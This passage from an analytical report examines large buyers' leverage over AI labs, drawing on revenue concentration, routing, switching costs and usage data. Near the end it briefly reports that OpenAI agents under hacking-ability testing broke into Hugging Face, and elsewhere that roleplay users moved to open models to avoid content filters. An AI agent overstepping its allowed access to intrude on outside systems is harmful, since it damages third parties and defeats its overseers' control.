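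Anthropic's own statements follow the first method. When three companies share 48% of sales, at least one of them must have 16% or more. Anthropic could not say that no customer provided more than 10% if it regarded the clouds as customers for the sales they handle. (The cloud companies are also customers in the ordinary sense, because they buy Claude for their own use, and one or more of them may be among the top five.)

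Anthropic has reason to count this way because, according to Reuters, it signs a contract directly with each marketplace customer, sets the prices and delivers the service. With that contract already in place, a customer might find it fairly easy to keep using Claude if Amazon stopped selling it. The customer could also buy Claude through Google or Microsoft.

However, a contract with Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the customer would do so. The customer may have chosen Amazon's marketplace because its finance department had already approved Amazon as a supplier, and another model in the same catalogue wouldn't need new approval. The cloud companies could encourage such a customer to stay. According to Alba and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models.

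The best measure is probably somewhere between the two. Suppose a cloud company handles 16% of Anthropic's revenue, and two thirds of that business would follow Claude elsewhere. The cloud company could then take away only the remaining third, about 5% of Anthropic's revenue, which would make it as important as an average top-five customer. The prospectus cannot show the real proportion, because no major cloud company has yet dropped Claude and left its customers to choose between staying and following it.

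### OpenAI's revenue and the dispute over accounting

Much less is known about OpenAI's customers. In late 2024, the company told Bloomberg that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions (Silicon UK, *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*, 2025). Anthropic earned most of its revenue at the time by selling its models to other companies, and it still does. Sacra reports that usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the other 21%.

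A lab that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions should depend less on any one buyer. A person who pays $20 a month has almost no effect on the Herfindahl index, and a contract dispute with one software company would not make a million such subscribers cancel. But the evidence that OpenAI's revenue comes mostly from subscriptions is two years old, and companies buy ChatGPT subscriptions too, so most of that revenue may not come from consumers.

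The two labs are also hard to compare because they record cloud sales differently. When a customer buys $1 worth of Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole $1 as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a marketing cost, which is called gross accounting. OpenAI uses net accounting for sales through Microsoft, so it counts only its own cut, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts at about 20 cents per $1. The method depends on which company is the main provider, or "principal", in the sale. Anthropic says it is the principal in its sales, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal. Futurum Group considers both positions defensible.

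OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to Reuters. Anthropic replied that it follows established practice. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms that the public prospectus still reports revenue gross, before subtracting cloud providers' fees. OpenAI's claim looks wrong for 2025, when subtracting those fees would have lowered Anthropic's revenue by only $351 million. It is more plausible for 2026, because fees to channel partners in the first half could have been as high as $2.8 billion, or 17% of the revenue Anthropic reported.

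The choice of accounting method can hide a lab's dependence on a cloud. Suppose a lab's customers spend $100 with it directly and another $100 on its models through Microsoft. Under gross accounting, half of the lab's revenue comes through Microsoft. If the lab books only 20 cents of each dollar spent through Microsoft, that share falls to $20 out of $120, or 17%. The 17% is a better guide to the income the lab would lose if Microsoft dropped its models, while the 50% shows how much of the demand for its models Microsoft could try to redirect. OpenAI's accounts would therefore tend to make Microsoft look like a smaller channel than it is.

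Under net accounting, sales through cloud providers would have made up 43% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue instead of 47%. The difference is small because Anthropic keeps most of each dollar from those sales.

### From revenue to leverage

A customer's share of revenue limits how much damage it can do by leaving. At the third-quarter pace, an average top-five customer spends about $2.85 billion a year with Anthropic. With the 50% margin and 80% replacement rate assumed in the earlier example, losing that customer would cost Anthropic about $285 million a year. Losing a customer with just under 10% of revenue could cost it about $680 million a year. Losses of this size would justify quite expensive account-level conditions, but not delaying a new model by several months.

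If all five acted together, they would control about $14 billion of annual spending. In the earlier example, that would be enough to win the $2 billion lab-wide condition if the lab could replace half the lost business, but not if it could replace 80%. They would also have to agree on what they wanted, and some may compete with one another.

All of this depends on the replacement rate, which no company reports. Anthropic's rapid growth does not establish it, because new customers who would have come anyway do not replace one who leaves. A better clue is that Anthropic spent $5 billion on higher-cost, short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, according to Sacra, presumably because it did not have enough of its own. That suggests a high replacement rate. Anthropic could also rent less if a large customer left. If demand slowed, however, the shortage could become a surplus, because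 Anthropic has committed to paying for vast amounts of computing power in the coming years.

Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Sacra reports. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have done nothing dangerous, since breaking a commercial term could mean reselling access without permission. Still, removing them all would cost Anthropic at least as much revenue as losing an average top-five customer.

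This gives a rough estimate of the revenue share a buyer would need to win one possible safety condition, that Anthropic enforce its rules much more strictly against everyone. If Anthropic earned the same margin on the buyer and the rule-breakers, and could replace lost revenue from each at the same rate, it would compare their shares of revenue. A buyer with 9% could win the condition, but one with 4% could not. Stricter enforcement would also catch some innocent customers, which raises the share a buyer would need, while Anthropic's own reasons to remove dangerous users lower it.

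The prospectus suggests that Amazon and Google also have limited influence over Anthropic as shareholders. The founders' company will have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to the cover pages, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. Strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that carries no votes. If Anthropic did give way to a cloud company, the cause would more likely be sales or data centres than shareholdings.

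A cloud company that uses its leverage over Anthropic to raise its marketplace fee has less leverage left for anything else, including safety, because Anthropic would lose less by leaving the marketplace. Suppose again that $100 of Claude sales costs Anthropic $50 to serve. With a fee of $16, Anthropic keeps $34. It would keep $50 if the customers bought directly, so it would be no worse off without the cloud company as long as 68% of the business switched to buying directly. With a fee of $35, Anthropic would keep only $15 through the marketplace, and it would break even if just 30% of the business switched.

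## What technical tests show about routing and moving between models

Anthropic's filings show how much business a large customer could take away. Whether leaving is worthwhile for the customer depends on its switching cost (*s* in the earlier inequality) and how much worse the replacement performs (*q*). Researchers have measured parts of both by running the same tasks on different models or on the same model with different software around it.

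### How a router works

A router lets the buyer's software write every request in one format, then translates it into the format that the chosen lab's API uses. The simplest routers follow fixed rules. For example, a shop might send product photographs to one model and refund disputes to another. As a fallback, a router can also send the same request to the next model on a list if the first returns an error or takes too long.

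A learned router replaces the fixed rules with a prediction. Its developers train a small model on past requests to estimate the chance that a cheap model would get a new one wrong. If that chance is above a threshold set by the buyer, say 20%, the request goes to an expensive model. "Where is my parcel?" might score 2%, while a complaint about three orders and a partial refund might score 45%. In a variant called a cascade, the cheap model answers first, and the router sends the request to the expensive model only if the answer fails a check.

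Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, give a formula for the cost. If a share *f* of requests goes to the expensive model, the average cost per request is

$$C = f\,p_H + (1-f)\,p_L$$

where $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the costs of a request on the expensive and the cheap model. Compared with using the expensive model for everything, the buyer saves a fraction $(1-f)(1-p_L/p_H)$.

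In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that was two and a half times the price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol cost $4 and $20. At those prices, a request with 600 input tokens and 400 output tokens costs 2.6 cents on Astra and 1.04 cents on Sol. A million such requests cost $26,000 if they all go to Astra. If a router sends 30% to Astra and the rest to Sol, they cost $15,080, or 42% less.

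The real saving would probably be smaller. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that hard requests tend to be longer. If the hard 30% were three times as long as the others, the saving would fall to 26%. List prices can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. TNW reports that Astra cost only 75% more than Sol per task at maximum effort. With that ratio and requests of equal length, the saving would be 30%.

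Both models in this example belong to OpenAI, so the buyer saves money without moving any work to another lab. The blogger Simon Willison notes that OpenAI's Astra costs the same per token as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so moving between the two labs' top models would save nothing on list price. A router that minimises cost mostly moves work from expensive models to cheap ones, regardless of which lab makes them.

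### Savings and losses of quality

RouteLLM (2024), an early learned router, chose between one strong model and one weak one. Its developers trained it on records of which answers people preferred. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, reported savings from published routers range from about half to four fifths of the cost, depending on the mix of tasks and how much quality the buyer will give up.

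Routers have done worse in side-by-side tests. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several on ten sets of difficult questions, with a pool of 13 leading models that included GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The baseline was sending every question to GPT-5, the most accurate single model. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, but several others could not match it at any cost. The automatic router sold by OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many labs' models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it drew on its own pool of models.

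More recent work also reports modest savings. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) introduces a router that, at its most accurate setting, cost about 86% as much as the best single model on RouterBench, an older benchmark. The strongest competing router cost about 93% as much.

In theory, routing could achieve far more. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect router, which always picked a model that would succeed, could match the best model's quality while cutting costs by 85%. Real routers fall short because they are better at recognising a question's subject than at predicting which model will answer it correctly. Li and colleagues found that leading routers did about as well as a simple rule that picks one model for each type of test, such as mathematics or code. In their separate trial with twenty small models, two of the leading routers chose a successful model for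 only about a quarter of the questions that at most three of the models could answer.

An example from Elbakoury and colleagues shows how much a router's savings depend on distinguishing easy requests from hard ones. Suppose a cheap model is right 90% of the time and an expensive one 99%, and the buyer wants 98%. A router that cannot make this distinction has to send 89% of all requests to the expensive model. Even if the cheap model costs a twenty-fifth as much, the buyer saves only about 11%.

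### Moving prompts

A prompt, the instructions that a buyer's software sends with each request, may work less well on a model it was not tuned for.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, tuned prompts for several models on a set of programming problems and then swapped the prompts between models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B solved 79.5% of the problems with its own best prompt but only 68.7% with the prompt tuned for GPT-5. GPT-5 lost much less, scoring 99.4% with its own prompt and 97.0% with Llama's. OpenAI's o3 also did worse with a prompt tuned for GPT-4o, an older model from the same lab, scoring 92.3%, six points below its best.

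Other experiments suggest the problem is smaller. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a test of logical inference. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 cases in which a prompt tuned for one model was used on another to solve chess puzzles. The new model's score improved in 31 cases and fell in 16.

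These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues compared a borrowed prompt with the best prompt they could find for the new model, while the other two experiments compared it with an untuned prompt. A buyer that moves its prompts unchanged will therefore probably have a working system, but may not get the best performance from the new model.

Rewriting the prompts can recover some of the difference. Wang and colleagues built a tool that learns how prompts for two models differ and translates new ones automatically. Translated prompts raised o3's score by 27% on a test of fixing software bugs and by 39% on a test of command-line tasks, compared with the old prompts unchanged.

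Amazon's researchers found a much smaller gain on a more routine job, extracting product details from catalogue listings. In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's Nova Lite model scored 75.1% with a standard prompt, 76.5% with an automatically translated one and 76.6% with one that experts had rewritten. The automatic method needed 97% less manual work. Task descriptions carried over well between models, but instructions about output format often needed changing.

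Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month because Anthropic was about to retire the model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested replacements. Two of OpenAI's open models failed immediately because they could not reliably produce the required format. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the other models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. Verint moved most of the work to Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rest to an Amazon model. Both answered correctly more often than Claude 3 Haiku, and the new system was cheaper and faster.

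Verint gained performance by switching, so *q* in the earlier inequality was negative. But it was replacing a small, old model on a fairly simple task. A company that uses the newest Claude model to write software would have more performance to lose by switching.

### Moving agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies the tools and controls which earlier information the model can use. Changing the harness can affect results as much as changing the model.

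*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of a set of software bugs in one harness and 34% in another. GPT-5 fixed 46% in the first harness and 12% in the second. Because both models did worse in the second harness, the test may only show that this harness was bad.

*PolyWorkBench* (2026) is better evidence that some models depend on their own lab's tools. It tested agents on long office tasks in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92% of the time in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, but only 70% of the time in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1, from a Chinese lab, scored between 78% and 79% in all four harnesses tested. Replacing Opus with GLM would therefore have lowered a buyer's success rate by about 14 percentage points in Claude Code but raised it by about 8 in Codex.

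A lab's harness can also work well for other labs' models. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's agent kit than in the researchers' own harness, but two Chinese models also improved in the kit, by 10.6% and 8.6%. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, trains its models on many different tools, and claims in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the model performs well in eight set-ups, including Claude Code and Codex. A lab trying to win customers from Anthropic or OpenAI has good reason to do this, because customers can then change the model and keep the harness.

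The effect of the harness also varies with the task. *BankerToolBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on investment banking work in three open-source harnesses. The choice of harness had a modest effect on quality but a large effect on how long the work took. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the best harness depends on both the model and the test, so a buyer cannot expect every model to do its best work in one neutral harness.

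The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every lab's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

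OpenAI had described the same features in July, after testing them on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI's programming interface can instead keep the reasoning and summarise older material. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

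A company that relies on these features would probably find it hard to switch labs halfway through a long task. OpenAI's interface retains reasoning that neither ARC Prize nor the customer can see, and another lab's model could not continue from it. A router that treats all models alike might have to give up much of the performance to avoid this dependence.

However, there may be other ways to get the same benefit. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's test, solved every level in an open-source harness that Anthropic did not make. The harness kept each game's history in an ordinary file that the model could search. The score is self-reported and apparently comes from the 25 public games, so it is not directly comparable with ARC Prize's figures. But it suggests that having a good memory matters more than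 whether the model's own lab built it. A buyer that keeps the record in its own files can give them to a different model later, although it has to build or maintain the harness.

### The components of switching cost

A router makes one part of switching very cheap and leaves most of the others.

| Component | Work involved in changing labs | What a router removes |
|---|---|---|
| Request format | Rewriting the code that contacts the lab | Nearly all of it |
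| Prompts | Revising instructions, especially on output format | Little; it can store a version for each model, but someone has to write them |
| Tests | Checking the new model on the buyer's own tasks | None; every model in the pool needs testing |
| Tool connections | Making sure the model uses databases and other software correctly | The translation between formats, but not differences in skill |
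| Stored context | Moving conversation histories and unfinished work | Some; it can pass on visible text but not hidden reasoning |
| Security approval | Reviewing the new lab and where it processes data | None; the router itself may need approval |
| Staff habits | Learning how the new model behaves | None, unless staff never deal with the model directly |

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied the code changes that open-source projects made after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models the projects used. A project that only sent prompts typically had to add 6 lines of code. The figure was 63 lines for agents, 155 for systems that searched documents and nearly 700 for projects that used a specially trained version of a model. Most projects moved to a newer model from the same lab, and only about 8% changed labs, so these figures probably understate the work of switching labs.

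Only 3% of the changes were to projects that already had a router or similar layer. These projects were no quicker to act, since 70% of their changes came after the old model had shut down, compared with 72% for projects without one. The layer made it easy to change models, but someone still had to notice the deadline and choose a replacement.

Testing and approval may take longer than the programming. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a newer model the first time, then cut this to a couple of weeks with a fixed set of tests and a guide to rewriting prompts. At Verint, internal reviews of bias, privacy, licensing, cost and location ruled out many models before anyone tested their answers. A router therefore isn't enough to give a large company a credible threat to leave. The company also needs to have tested and approved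 a second lab in advance.

### What routers optimise

Elbakoury and colleagues define the router's task as minimising cost while keeping average quality above some level. Li and colleagues also compare speed, which can differ greatly between models with similar cost and accuracy. Two such models took about 262 and 32 seconds on the same test.

None of these measures covers how a lab tests or releases its models. A lab that delays a model to fix a security weakness gains nothing from such a router, and may lose requests to a rival that releases sooner. A model that declines borderline requests could also lose work if the buyer counts every refusal as a failure. But buyers can choose measures that favour more cautious models, as Verint did when it scored "I don't know" above a confident wrong answer.

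Averages can also hide serious harm. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a cheap model is right 99% of the time, but all its errors are on questions about dangerous drug combinations. A router that targets 99% average quality could send every question to that model. The buyer can prevent this with a fixed rule that sends all questions about drug combinations to a better model, whatever the cost.

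### Approved lists

A buyer could use the same kind of fixed rule to enforce a safety condition, by limiting the router to models from labs that meet it. Suppose an insurer spends $30 million a year with each of three labs. It announces that from January its router will use only models from labs that let outside evaluators test every new model before release. Two labs agree and the third refuses. The insurer, which has already tested and approved the other two labs' models for all its work, removes the third lab's models from the router. If the replacements cost 5% more for the same work, the insurer pays an extra $1.5 million a year.

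The insurer must also remove the third lab from the fallback list. Otherwise, a brief failure at the other two labs would send requests back to the excluded one. Someone also has to check that the remaining labs allow the outside tests, because a router can only enforce the list it is given.

The list makes the insurer's threat credible, but the threat is still small. The third lab would lose only $3 million a year, assuming the 50% margin and 80% replacement rate used earlier. It would refuse outside testing if the testing cost more than that, for example by delaying a profitable release by a week. A company that ran a router for many customers could threaten a much larger loss, but it might lose the customers who wanted the excluded models, like a cloud company that drops a lab.

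A short list of models need not give much worse results. Li and colleagues found that adding models to a router's pool helped less and less, and that a small, carefully chosen pool could do better than a larger random one. They chose the models by accuracy, however, so a list chosen for safety might perform worse if it left out the strongest model. The buyer also needs control over the list. When Li and colleagues tested OpenRouter's automatic router, buyers did not have this control because the company chose the pool.

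*The future of AI is model routing* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, similarly recommends that companies protect data by using routing to ensure that only approved, private or region-specific models process certain types of it. That is an account-level condition, and IDC names no company that does it. Verint's internal review does produce an approved list, but its criteria concern Verint's own legal and business risks. Neither IDC nor any of these routing studies identifies a buyer that approves models according to how safely a lab develops or releases them. Some buyers may do so privately, since companies rarely publish such lists. A list can also work against safeguards, as the US military's replacement of Claude shows.

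## What usage and spending data show about how buyers switch

Technical tests measure switching costs, but buyers may not switch even when those costs are low. Much of the public evidence on what buyers do comes from OpenRouter, the company whose automatic router Li and colleagues tested. OpenRouter is mainly a marketplace where one account gives a developer access to hundreds of models. It charges 5.5% on the credits its customers buy and publishes how many tokens each model processes per day.

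### What happens when a new model arrives

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected these daily counts for 249 models from January to April 2025 and studied three releases. For each, he compared use of the new model with use of its most likely competitors around the launch. If customers were switching, use of those older models should have fallen as use of the new one rose.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gained users quickly, and the initial jump levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the DeepSeek and Llama models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash overtook every model in its comparison group without visibly taking use from any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious drop in the use of other models, though Google at first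 limited how much each developer could use it.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extends the OpenRouter data to December 2025 and finds the same pattern. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share within a week of its launch in August, helped by subsidised prices and a free offer in the coding tool Roo Code. But use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, continued on its previous trend.

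These results suggest that customers change models readily but change labs less often. A customer who moves from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 puts no competitive pressure on Anthropic, because Anthropic keeps that customer's spending.

Even so, the labs' shares of OpenRouter's traffic changed a great deal. According to Demirer and colleagues, Anthropic peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google reached just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI gained a large share in late August. Growth in total traffic probably explains these changes. Daily traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied, so a lab could lose share without losing any of its existing business.

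A buyer could use this growth as leverage by threatening to give all its new projects to a rival while leaving its existing software as it is. New projects have no old prompts to rewrite, so the buyer could easily carry out this threat, and a lab that expects the account to triple might take it seriously.

Comparing use before and after a launch can also miss gradual switching. Demirer and colleagues saw demand for DeepSeek's chat model and Claude 3.7 flatten as Gemini 2.5 Pro grew. Google may have been winning customers who would otherwise have chosen one of those two models. A coincidence can also look like an effect of the launch, for instance if a popular app joins OpenRouter that week.

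### Using several models at once

Fradkin found that multi-homing, the use of more than one model, was common in four popular apps, two for coding and two for chatting with invented characters. In both coding apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. But the data combine all of an app's users, so an app would appear to multi-home even if half its users always chose Claude and the other half always chose Gemini.

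Records for individual companies show less multi-homing. Demirer and colleagues studied Azure's usage data from July 2023 to June 2025. Over that period, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50%, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the firms used the other models mostly for experiments.

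Almost all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so many of these firms were probably using two models from the same lab. But a firm that used GPT-4o through Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear in the data only as an OpenAI customer.

If companies divide their work between labs in a similar way, this should help them negotiate. Unlike a buyer that splits its spending equally, one that keeps 90% with a single lab and uses a second for experiments gives up little leverage over the first. It also has a working account elsewhere.

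### How long users stay

*State of AI*, by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), is a larger study of OpenRouter, covering over 100 trillion tokens. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They had records of when each request was made, which model answered it and how many tokens it used, but they did not see what users typed.

Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model, then counted how many were active in later months. Retention was highest among users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. About 40% of them were still using the model five months later, and people who started later left faster. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that a model keeps its early users when it is the first that can do a particular job, because those users build their software around it.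 The pattern fits that explanation, but the researchers did not ask users why they stayed.

The loss of 60% in five months may overstate how easily users leave a lab, because the study measures loyalty to a model. It counts a user who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet as lost, and also a developer who finished a project. Some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again after two or three months. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users tried other models and came back, which would mean that switching was easy in both directions.

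### Sensitivity to price

Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with an elasticity, the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated one from 32,539 daily observations of open models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies, called hosts, often sell access to the same open model at different prices. In simplified form, the equation was

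$$\log Q_{imt} = \beta \log P_{imt} + \text{(speed and other features)} + \text{(fixed effects)}$$

where $Q_{imt}$ is the number of tokens that host *i* processed with model *m* on day *t*, $P_{imt}$ is the host's price and $\beta$ is the elasticity. The fixed effects remove differences that might be confused with the effect of price.

Adjusting only for the date gave a price elasticity of −0.55. This figure is too close to zero, because better models tend to cost more and still attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model gave −1.08. The preferred estimate, −1.11, also adjusted for each host's usual popularity and for daily changes in demand for each model. It implies that a host that raises its price by 10% loses about 10% of its traffic. The uncertainty around this estimate is wide, ranging from roughly −0.7 to −1.5.

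This is a weak response, given that these customers could get the identical model from another host without rewriting any prompts. Some of the response may come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a cheaper host automatically. Customers would probably respond even less to a price difference between two labs, because the labs' models are not identical. However, the estimates cover only short-run changes, and companies may need months to act on a price difference.

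Aubakirova and colleagues report a much weaker relationship, in which a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But they also compared different models, so their figure, like the −0.55, can't be used to predict what would happen if one lab cut its prices.

These estimates matter for the replacement rate because a lab that loses a large buyer might try to attract others with a discount. Suppose a lab sells 100 units at $1 each, and each unit costs 50 cents to provide. With an elasticity of −1.11, a 10% price cut would raise sales to about 112 units but lower the lab's gross profit from $50 to $45. If demand for a lab's models is no more sensitive to price than this, a discount for all customers would reduce its profit further. The lab would have to replace the buyer from a waiting list, through market growth, or by offering discounts only to selected customers.

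### Why users choose one model over another

Price and quality explain much of the switching in these data. Taboga describes a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Programmers seem to care more about quality. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Anthropic received over 60% of spending on programming for most of the period they studied, although its models were among the more expensive.

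Some roleplay users, who write stories or talk with invented characters, may have switched models to avoid safeguards. Closed models, which customers can use only on terms their developers set, handled about 70% of roleplay traffic in May 2025 but 42% by late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute part of open models' appeal to their weaker content filters. Price is another possible reason, since Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores. Either way, a lab that tightened its filters would risk losing these users, though most are not large organisations that could negotiate with it.

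### The falling share of the leading American labs

In late 2025, open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic. That share did not last, although Aubakirova and colleagues had described roughly 30% as an equilibrium. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, estimated weekly traffic at three dates. The second column of the table covers closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The third, calculated from his figures, covers all other models, including open models from the same four labs.

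| Week beginning | Four labs' closed models (trillion tokens) | All other models (trillion tokens) | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell by almost two thirds in six months, while their traffic nearly tripled. As in 2025, most of the drop in share came from new use going to other models. If the labs had kept their 62% share, they would have processed about 36 trillion tokens in the final week instead of 13 trillion.

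Closed models' share of spending probably fell much less than their share of tokens. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter in 2025 which found that closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones. At that ratio, closed models' 23% of tokens would account for about 64% of spending. The ratio may have changed since, and some newer open models are expensive. The last week in the table also may not have been typical, because it began only four days after the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with prices close to those of the leading American labs.

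Kimi K3's launch also showed that limited computing capacity can make switching harder. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone. A large buyer that threatens to leave needs a rival with enough spare capacity to take its work, and a good new model may attract more customers than its developer can serve.

### Why large companies may behave differently

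OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and Demirer and colleagues describe them as disproportionately young and start-up-oriented. Programming made up nearly half of recent traffic, and roleplay about 15%. These customers also chose a service meant mainly to make switching models easy. To switch labs, a bank would have to review the new lab's security and perhaps pay out the rest of a minimum-spend contract.

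OpenRouter is also small. In April 2025, its customers were spending just over $200,000 a day, or about $73 million a year, while Anthropic alone earned nearly $4.6 billion in 2025. Azure's AI service processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled in the whole year.

The OpenRouter studies therefore probably show how buyers behave with most switching costs removed. Large companies should usually switch more slowly, although one with an annual bill of $100 million has a reason to move faster, because a saving of a few percent can pay for a migration project. Large companies also change models quickly when the new one comes from the same lab. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Azure customers using the two most popular older models immediately fell steeply.

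### Business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic

Ramp's payment records cover a wider range of American businesses. Each month, Ramp reports how many of its customers pay for each lab's products. The table's January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), and its April figures come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026).

| Share of businesses | January 2026 | April 2026 |
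|---|---|---|
| Paying OpenAI | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| Paying Anthropic | 19.5% | 34.4% |
| Paying for any AI | 46.8% | 50.6% |
| Paying both labs, at least | 8.6% | 16.1% |

The last row is calculated from the other three. In April, the shares of businesses paying OpenAI and paying Anthropic added up to 66.7%, but only 50.6% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 16.1% must have paid both. That is almost a third of the businesses that paid for AI.

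Anthropic gained 14.9 percentage points in these three months, and OpenAI lost 3.6. Even if all of OpenAI's loss had gone to Anthropic, it would explain only about a quarter of Anthropic's gain. Overall adoption rose by 3.8 points, so much of the rest probably came from businesses that added Anthropic while keeping another supplier. The Azure data could not show this much multi-homing between labs, although a business counts as paying both labs even if it buys only one subscription from one of them.

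A later release, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, puts OpenAI at 39.5% and Anthropic at 42.4%. That would mean both labs had gained since April, but the figures may not be comparable. Ramp has changed how it identifies purchases from each lab, and its sample has grown from over 50,000 businesses to over 70,000, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

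The investors and executives in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* mainly cite cost as the reason businesses might change supplier. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, calls the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" and says some open models are just as good.

### OpenAI's revenue after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. If large buyers punish labs for safety failures, OpenAI's revenue is an obvious place to look for the effect.

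OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the quarter when the break-in became public, from roughly $6.7 billion to $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). But a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times (2026) put the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast.

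In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, a much higher starting point than the other report gave. If both reports were right, OpenAI's run rate would have fallen by more than a quarter in two months.

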